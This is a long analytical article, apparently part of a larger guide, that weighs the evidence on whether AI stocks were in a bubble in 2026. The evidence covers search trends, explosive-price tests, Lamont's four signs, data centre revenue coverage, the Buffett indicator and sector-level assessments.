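*The Economist*'s *How to spot a bubble* (2025) looked at Google searches for investment fads, on the theory that ordinary investors' interest in a bubble peaks just before it bursts. The magazine tried searches because valuations had been so little help in timing bubbles. According to another version of the article, *How to spot a bubble bursting*, there was no correlation between valuations and stock returns over a year.

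The fads included bitcoin, Dogecoin and groups of shares in cannabis, wearable technology and space companies. Two others, both from 2021, were Cathie Wood's ARKK fund and special-purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which raise money before finding a business to buy. The investment blog Capital Spectator (2025) quotes the main result that each price dropped considerably in the 12 months after searches peaked. For bitcoin, ARKK, SPACs and the video-game retailer GameStop, prices and searches peaked at almost exactly the same time.

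That close match is partly a reason for caution. People search for an investment because its price is soaring, so the peak in searches will often fall near the peak in price, and prices are always lower after their peak. An investor also cannot recognise the peak month for searches until later months are lower. If monthly searches run 40, 60, 80, 100 and 70, each of 60, 80 and 100 is a record when it happens. Selling at the first record would mean selling two months before the peak. The analysis also started from known manias, so it could not show how often searches surge without a crash.

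The AI boom does not fit this idea neatly. *A Framework for Identifying Stock Market Bubbles Using Data and Sentiment* (El Alj, 2025), written for the investment research company Trading Central, reported that searches for "AI bubble" jumped in the spring of 2025 and peaked that autumn. The Nasdaq set a record a year later. The paper dates from November 2025, so searches may have climbed higher since, which again shows how hard it is to recognise a peak at the time.

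The comparison isn't quite fair to *The Economist*, because its analysts counted searches for the fads themselves. Those searches mostly reflect enthusiasm, while people who search for "AI bubble" are often worried. Greenwood and Stolborg's study of individual shares also suggests that enthusiasm is the better warning. According to its abstract, reprinted in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), the risk of a crash was highest after analysts' most bullish forecasts. Few investors were betting against those shares as prices rose.

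Mania and worry both raise the bubble index, but they could have different relationships with later returns. A regression with separate scores for each would show which one produces the 11 percent improvement, and whether a high index in 2026 came from the more useful one.

### The market after the September reading

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

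Chip companies did worse. According to 24/7 Wall St., the PHLX index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. CFi.CN put Nvidia about 48 percent below its peak in late November. Xinhua reported the Nasdaq at 24,187 after another drop on 4 December. That was only half a percent below its close on 5 November.

Few investors could have used the study to avoid the November fall, because the September reading became public only in November. The German article about it was online by 19 November, two weeks after the worst day. Someone who sold at the close on 5 November would have avoided very little further loss by 4 December.

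The fall fits the study's warning, but it would not be very surprising without a bubble. If the Nasdaq's yearly return typically differs from its average by 25 percentage points, and each month's return is independent of the last, its two-month return typically differs from its average by about 25 / √6, or 10 points. A drop of 12 or 13 percent from a record is therefore well within the usual range. The reasons Reuters gives could also lower the value of soundly priced companies, since slower data centre construction would reduce chipmakers' expected profits.

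The fall also cannot show which of the study's models was right. Suppose that a drop this large within three months of a bubble reading is twice as likely if the market is in a bubble as if it is not. Seeing one would raise a 40 percent probability of a bubble to 57 percent and a 97 percent probability to 98.5 percent, so people who trusted either figure would have little reason to switch to the other.

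The finding about returns concerns periods of 12 and 24 months, so the returns from September 2026 will not be known until September 2027 and September 2028. They will add only one case to the very few available. A large loss would fit the index but could also be bad luck, and a gain would not refute a forecast that typically misses by more than 20 points.

### What it cost to act early

Warnings about AI shares also came before the October record. When the Nasdaq dropped suddenly on a Friday in June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999* that the drop looked like a crack in the story behind the boom. In September, CBS News reported in *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* that some Wall Street analysts thought the rally was ending. Investors who sold on either occasion missed the rise to the October record,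 although the autumn fall would have offset some or all of that gain.

Acting on the classic early warning would have cost investors far more in missed gains. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The Nasdaq was then around 1,300, and it went on to roughly quadruple (Mark, 2026, *Greenspan called it irrational exuberance. The Nasdaq quadrupled anyway*). The table shows how much three investors, who each had $1,000 in the Nasdaq when Greenspan spoke, would have had at its peak in March 2000 and its low in October 2002, excluding dividends and interest.

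| Choice in December 1996 | Value in March 2000 | Value in October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything in the Nasdaq | $3,900 | $860 |
| Sell half | $2,400 | $930 |
| Sell everything | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The investor who sold everything ended up ahead, and interest on the cash would have widened the lead. But that investor could buy back at a lower price only during brief periods between July 2002 and March 2003, when the news was bad and few people wanted technology shares. Anyone who gave up waiting in 1999 and bought back near the top did worst.

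Investors who wait in cash for prices to fall give up returns even when shares rise at an ordinary pace. If cash earns 4 percent a year and shares return 10 percent, then after five years shares must fall about 24 percent for an investor who held cash to match one who held shares. Professional investors may have to stop waiting sooner, because clients may withdraw their money.

Staying in can be just as costly. One of the CEIBS guide's writers put what was then a fortune to them into a single internet share after finishing high school, and lost almost all of it in the dot-com crash. Selling part of a holding limits both kinds of regret. In the Greenspan example, the investor who sold half still more than doubled the original $1,000 by March 2000, and had $500 in cash when the crash came.

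## What other evidence said about AI stocks in 2026

Share prices, share sales and company revenue are also evidence of whether AI stocks are in a bubble, and none of them depends on how a language model scores *The Economist*. A high reading on the bubble index is easier to believe if they also show signs of a bubble.

### Tests for explosive prices

The best-known statistical test for bubbles needs only a record of prices. Peter Phillips of Yale, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published it in 2015, and central banks use it to monitor markets. It looks for explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps getting faster. In simplified form, the test fits the equation

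*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *α* + *βy*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

where *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the price in month *t* and *e*ₜ is noise. If *β* is zero, the price rises at a steady average rate, with unpredictable ups and downs. If *β* is positive, the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets. A share that gained 2 percent every month for ten years would rise more than tenfold, but its *β* would be zero. A share that gained 2, 3 and then 4.5 percent would have a *β* of about 0.5, because each month's gain is 2 points plus half of everything gained so far.

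Researchers repeat the calculation for many stretches of the record and compare the highest score with scores from simulated prices that contain no bubble. Each month's score uses only prices up to that month, so an investor could have calculated it at the time, as Fama's challenge requires.

In *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026) found clear signs of a bubble in most of the Magnificent Seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. They warned that index fund investors may be less diversified than they think.

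Their earlier study, *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (2025), dates the bubbles between January 2017 and January 2025, allowing for movements in the market and in each company's industry. All seven shares and the Nasdaq had bubbles at some point. Between 2017 and 2021, Nvidia and Microsoft had the longest bubbles, while Nvidia and Tesla had the fastest growth. From December 2022 to January 2025, the Nasdaq and every company except Apple were in a bubble.

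The signal is not especially strong. Only Nvidia and Tesla showed even "mildly explosive" growth, and only in the earlier period. In the AI years, all the shares were close to the boundary between ordinary and explosive growth, where the two are hard to tell apart.

Prices can also grow explosively without speculation. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote *Bubbles Talk*, simulated markets with no bubble. In these markets, a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and then matures. Investors expect the extra dividends, so prices accelerate before companies pay them. The researchers set the test to give false alarms 5 percent of the time, but it signalled a bubble in 93 percent of the simulated price records, and in every case when they applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends.

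They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They measured how the Nasdaq had moved with American investment in information technology, patents and productivity from 2006 to 2019, and used that relationship to estimate what the index should have been worth from 2020 to 2025. The Nasdaq was on average about 17 percent below the estimate, and no explosive growth remained in the gap between actual and estimated prices. When they applied the same method to the dot-com boom, some explosive growth remained between December 1999 and March 2000, but this result was statistically weak and disappeared with some other choices of data.

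The table compares the two teams' results for each company. Chen and colleagues' company-level adjustment uses revenue and research spending per share.

| Company | Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Chen and colleagues, standard test | Chen and colleagues, adjusted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Bubble | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Amazon | Bubble | Not explosive | Not explosive |
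| Apple | No bubble | Not explosive | Explosive |
| Meta | Bubble | Not explosive | Not explosive |
| Microsoft | Bubble | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Nvidia | Bubble | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Tesla | Bubble | Explosive | Explosive |

The last two columns cover more than the AI boom, and Tesla's signal includes a long episode in 2020 and 2021. Apple's signal may reflect a poor estimate of what its shares were worth, since revenue and research spending explained only about 40 percent of the variation in its price. Nvidia, the most important case here, had the strongest signal of the seven on the standard test, but its growth in revenue and research spending was enough to explain that signal.

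That adjustment probably overstates the justified value of the market as a whole. In the 2006 to 2019 relationship, a 10 percent rise in technology investment raises the estimated value of the Nasdaq by about 23 percent, if nothing else changes. In the 1975 to 1990 relationship, which the team used for the dot-com boom, the same rise adds only about 4 percent. Data centre equipment counts as technology investment, so companies that spend too much during a bubble also raise the value that the test treats as justified. If four fifths of a bubble passed into the technology measures, the test could detect only the remaining fifth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they do not treat the result as proof that there was no speculation.

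The two teams also disagree about the Nasdaq on the standard test, before any adjustment to it. Chen and colleagues found no explosive growth after 2020 in inflation-adjusted prices going back to 1975, while Basele and colleagues found a bubble in data that began in 2017. A test that depends this much on its settings can't confirm a 97 percent reading. Both data sets also end well before September 2026.

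Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the asset manager GMO, uses a simpler rule in *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026). He calls any price more than two standard deviations above its long-term, inflation-adjusted trend a bubble. GMO found over 300 of these across many kinds of assets. In large, developed stock markets, prices had always returned to the old trend until the American market peaked in December 2021. The Magnificent Seven lost almost half their value in 2022, but the market recovered before falling all the way back to its trend. Grantham expects it to get there eventually. The rule doesn't give a date, though, and it depends on the old trend still being the right one.

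### Lamont's four signs

In his January 2026 essay *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Owen Lamont defined a bubble as a self-sustaining rise in prices that leads to speculative trading in an obviously overvalued asset. He looks at what companies and investors do as well as at prices, and checks for four signs he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse."

| Sign | January 2026 | November 2026 |
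|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Plausible but not clear-cut | Stronger, after real long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point |
| Bubble beliefs: many investors think prices are too high but will keep rising | Present | Present |
| Issuance: companies sell more new shares than they buy back | Absent | Present |
| Inflows: many new buyers enter the market | Present | Present |

In January, Lamont saw three of the four signs of a bubble but did not conclude that there was one, because he gives more weight to overvaluation and issuance, which are easier to measure and compare over time. The evidence of overvaluation was mixed. Shares were expensive relative to profits, but he estimated that they would return 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points a year more than bonds. In the dot-com bubble, that margin was zero or negative.

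*Bubble Watch, Part 1* treats share issuance as a useful signal because executives know their companies better than outsiders do. Asking Nvidia's chief executive whether its shares are overpriced is unlikely to help, since executives usually call their shares cheap. Checking whether Nvidia is buying or selling its own shares is more useful. The signal is imperfect because companies sell shares for many other reasons.

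By June, Lamont was comparing 2026 with 1999. Fortune (2026) reported that expected long-term earnings growth for the S&P 500 had reached 20.2 percent, above the 18.6 percent of the 2000 peak. At 20.2 percent a year, earnings would reach about two and a half times their starting level in five years.

The missing sign, net share issuance, then appeared. Lichtenberg reports that, by Lamont's count, American companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the 12 months to 12 November 2026, after buying back a net $69 billion in the previous 12 months. But $2.2 trillion of that came from the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June. Lamont counts SpaceX's full market value, even though a company going public normally sells only a small part of its shares. Without SpaceX, net issuance falls from 3.1 percent of the market's value to about 0.25 percent.

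The rest of the total is also concentrated. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, more than the $192 billion left after removing SpaceX, so all other companies together must have bought back a net amount of about $84 billion. Lamont says companies may have switched to selling shares because the shares are overpriced or because they need money to build data centres. He told Lichtenberg that he was unsure and that it "could be both." The concentration favours the second explanation, since executives throughout the market would have reason to sell if shares in general were overpriced. It could also mean that only AI shares are overpriced.

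The starting level of net buybacks is also uncertain. In his January essay, Lamont put it at around $500 billion a year, but he now gives $69 billion for nearly the same period. A change in method could explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, though, when he wrote "not yet," companies were already close to selling more stock than they bought back.

Lamont told Lichtenberg that he would be certain of a bubble if, among other things, the AI company Anthropic went public successfully and hundreds of smaller companies followed, at about five a week. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day of trading, 19 November, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic's IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026). That was a good first day, but a smaller rise than in the full bubble Lamont had described in January, in which many new shares double on their first day.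 He had also imagined the Magnificent Seven issuing $1 trillion of shares, nearly four times what they have issued.

The 70 percent figure is Lamont's judgement about the whole American market. He has no formula for turning four signs into a probability, so another economist with the same data could reasonably choose 50 or 80. The figure is more useful as a record of how and why an expert who had publicly rejected the bubble label changed his mind.

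### Can revenue pay for the data centres?

The best argument against a bubble is that customers are paying for AI infrastructure. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, published by the technology newsletter Exponential View on 30 November, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Companies in past busts built before they had paying customers, but AI companies so far have not.

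Other figures on sales, demand and valuations support this argument. Nvidia's revenue rose from $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year (Wang and Chen, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, 2026) to $115.8 billion in the third (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). *Reality check for artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 assessment by the asset manager Vontobel, reports that major suppliers of chips and memory expect shortages until at least 2029. By its measure, the price of American technology shares relative to earnings was 49 percent of its dot-com peak.

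This will be hard to sustain. Warren and Gildea calculate that AI infrastructure revenue must grow 64 percent a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. If today's yearly cost is 100, revenue is 143, and two years of 64 percent growth would raise it to about 385. The committed data centres would therefore raise the yearly cost to nearly four times today's. The table shows the effect of slower or faster growth if companies build everything they have committed to.

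| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years (today's cost = 100) | Share of the new cost covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 206 | 54% |
| 40% | 280 | 73% |
| 64% | 385 | 100% |
| 96% | 549 | 143% |

Growth of 64 percent would only cover the cost, and keeping today's margin would take growth of about 96 percent a year. Companies could build less if demand disappoints, because they can still cut undelivered chip orders. That would protect data centre owners but hurt Nvidia and other suppliers.

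The 143 percent also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Wang and Chen give a payback condition, which in simplified form is

yearly revenue ≥ *K* / *L* + *O* + *rK*

where *K* is the cost of building, *L* the useful life in years, *O* the yearly running cost and *r* the return that investors require. Take an invented data centre that costs $100 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run, with a required return of 10 percent. If it lasts five years, it needs $40 billion of revenue a year. If it lasts three, it needs about $53 billion. Revenue of $57 billion would cover 143 percent of the yearly cost in the first case but only 107 percent in the second.

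Warren and Gildea do not treat today's revenue as proof of safety. In Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies, three in four booms that needed heavy construction ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 percent within three years of the peak. AI already has two traits of those busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and companies are paying for construction with outside money, much of it borrowed.

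### Who keeps the profits

In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, published on 23 November, the Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman (2026) divides the total value of American shares by the country's yearly economic output, or GDP. He uses this ratio, known as the Buffett indicator after the investor Warren Buffett, instead of forecasting AI revenue, which he doesn't trust himself to do. On 30 September, the ratio was well above its dot-com peak. AI-related companies made up almost half the value of the S&P 500 and accounted for most of the ratio's rise in recent years.

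A high ratio can have an innocent cause, because it combines how expensive shares are with how large profits are:

market value / GDP = (market value / profits) × (profits / GDP)

If shares sell for 20 times profits and profits are 10 percent of GDP, the ratio of market value to GDP is 200 percent. If profits grow to 12 percent of GDP, the ratio rises to 240 percent even though shares still sell for 20 times profits. New listings can also raise it. If the measure counts only listed shares, SpaceX added about $2.2 trillion to the market value by going public.

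Krugman considers explanations other than a bubble. AI might make the economy grow much faster, though productivity growth is only slightly above its 20-year average. It might also shift income from workers to the owners of companies, and workers' share of national income has already fallen substantially. Even if profits rise rapidly, he doubts that today's leading AI companies will keep them. Competitors such as the makers of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer most of the performance at a fraction of the cost. He argues that investors have valued the companies building AI infrastructure as future Microsofts, when they may turn out like WorldCom, a telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002.

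This is a better objection to AI share prices than the Buffett indicator, and it does not contradict Exponential View's estimate. A business with revenue of 143 and costs of 100 earns 43 a year. Investors who buy it for 860 pay 20 times profits, and those who buy it for 2,580 pay 60 times. Revenue covers the same share of costs in both cases, but only a business that can keep competitors away for decades is likely to be worth the higher price. Cheap competition would also make the required 64 percent growth harder to reach, because companies would have to sell far more computing to earn the same revenue.

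Krugman admits he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble in 2005, because AI is a radically new technology. His article also appeared after the autumn fall in share prices, when the case for a bubble was easier to make.

Shares could fall sharply even if Krugman is wrong. The research on corrections that Randall reported on comes from *The AI boom*, an August 2026 post on the European Central Bank's blog. Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), who are economists at the bank but write in their own names, argue that a correction is likely whether or not prices are rational. At first, if a new technology failed, it would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many others. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, investors can't avoid the risk and demand a higher return for bearing it, which lowers share prices.

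The dividend formula shows how success can then lower a share's price. A share that will pay $2 next year is worth $100 if investors require a 7 percent return and expect dividends to grow 5 percent a year. If the technology succeeds and expected growth rises to 5.5 percent, but the required return rises to 8 percent, the share is worth $80.

If investors are also overconfident, the fall can be larger. Andersson and colleagues warn that governments and central banks can do less to soften the damage than they could after 2000, because they have less scope to cut interest rates or spend more. Households in the euro area hold about €440 billion in American technology shares, often through index funds and without realising how concentrated these holdings are.

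The post illustrates its argument with stylised price paths and does not estimate how likely a correction is in any given year. Its historical examples are all technologies whose shares crashed, as are GMO's. Its argument implies that a correction is likely with or without a bubble, so it cannot help investors choose between readings of 40 and 97 percent.

### A different verdict for each part of the industry

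In a May 2026 review, Wang and Chen think that asking whether "AI" is in a bubble is too broad. They propose five checks: how much a company's business depends on AI, whether expected profits justify its value, whether its share price shows explosive growth, how much hype and share issuance there is, and whether its investment can pay for itself. The results would place each part of the industry in one of four groups, which they call buildout, boom, bubble risk and fragile bubble.

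They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics." They see the greatest danger in highly valued private developers of AI models, companies that sell AI applications at thin profits, and speculative data centre projects. The valuations of the largest listed suppliers are much better supported by large revenue, high margins and scarce products. But customers may be ordering more chips than they need during the shortage, which would make today's sales a poor guide to later ones.

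The review contains no new measurements. Wang and Chen describe how researchers could run the five checks and what data they would need, but they base their verdict on a reading of existing evidence, so the review is best taken as an informed opinion about where to look.

Wang and Chen's distinction conflicts with the price tests. Basele and colleagues found the signs of a bubble concentrated in companies like Nvidia, which Wang and Chen consider among the best supported. The disagreement is over whether Nvidia's rapid revenue growth justifies the rapid rise in its share price, which depends on how long that revenue will last. The group Wang and Chen consider riskiest mattered less to ordinary investors in May, when they could not easily buy shares in private model developers. Anthropic's listing has begun to make that easier.

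The bubble index covers markets as a whole, so when it reads 40 percent, the chance of a bubble could be much higher in some AI companies and low in others.

### How independent the evidence is

Like the index, most of these sources indicate that investors had unusual reason for concern in 2026, but they offer less support for near-certainty about a bubble. Lamont puts the odds no higher than 70 percent, Krugman has doubts, and Wang and Chen see a bubble only in parts of the industry. Edward Chancellor, a former colleague of Grantham's, states flatly that there is a bubble but gives no probability. The adjusted price tests and the revenue figures are evidence against a bubble.

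The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests, because economists and fund managers read *The Economist* and each other. Lamont's evidence of bubble beliefs comes from surveys of investors, and Kim and colleagues found that press stories about crashes change how investors answer surveys. An article warning of a bubble can therefore raise the bubble index and also strengthen one of Lamont's four signs by influencing the investors who read it.

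Even people who never read the press react to the same share prices. When prices rise sharply, journalists write about bubbles, the Buffett indicator climbs, tests for explosive growth give higher scores, and companies have more reason to sell shares. All of this would also happen in a boom that later profits justified.

Combining other evidence with the articles can count the same evidence twice, as combining overlapping article scores can. Suppose a sign is three times as likely to appear in a bubble as otherwise. It raises a 40 percent probability of a bubble to 67 percent if it is independent of the articles, but adds nothing if it reflects only the rise in prices that journalists were already writing about.

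Revenue is the most independent evidence here and the most favourable to AI shares. Customers' payments for computing do not depend directly on press coverage or Nvidia's share price, but they can still depend on investment. Wang and Chen warn of circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers and get the money back as sales. Young AI companies also pay for computing with money raised from investors. If share prices fell far enough to cut off that money, some of the revenue that now supports the case against a bubble would disappear.
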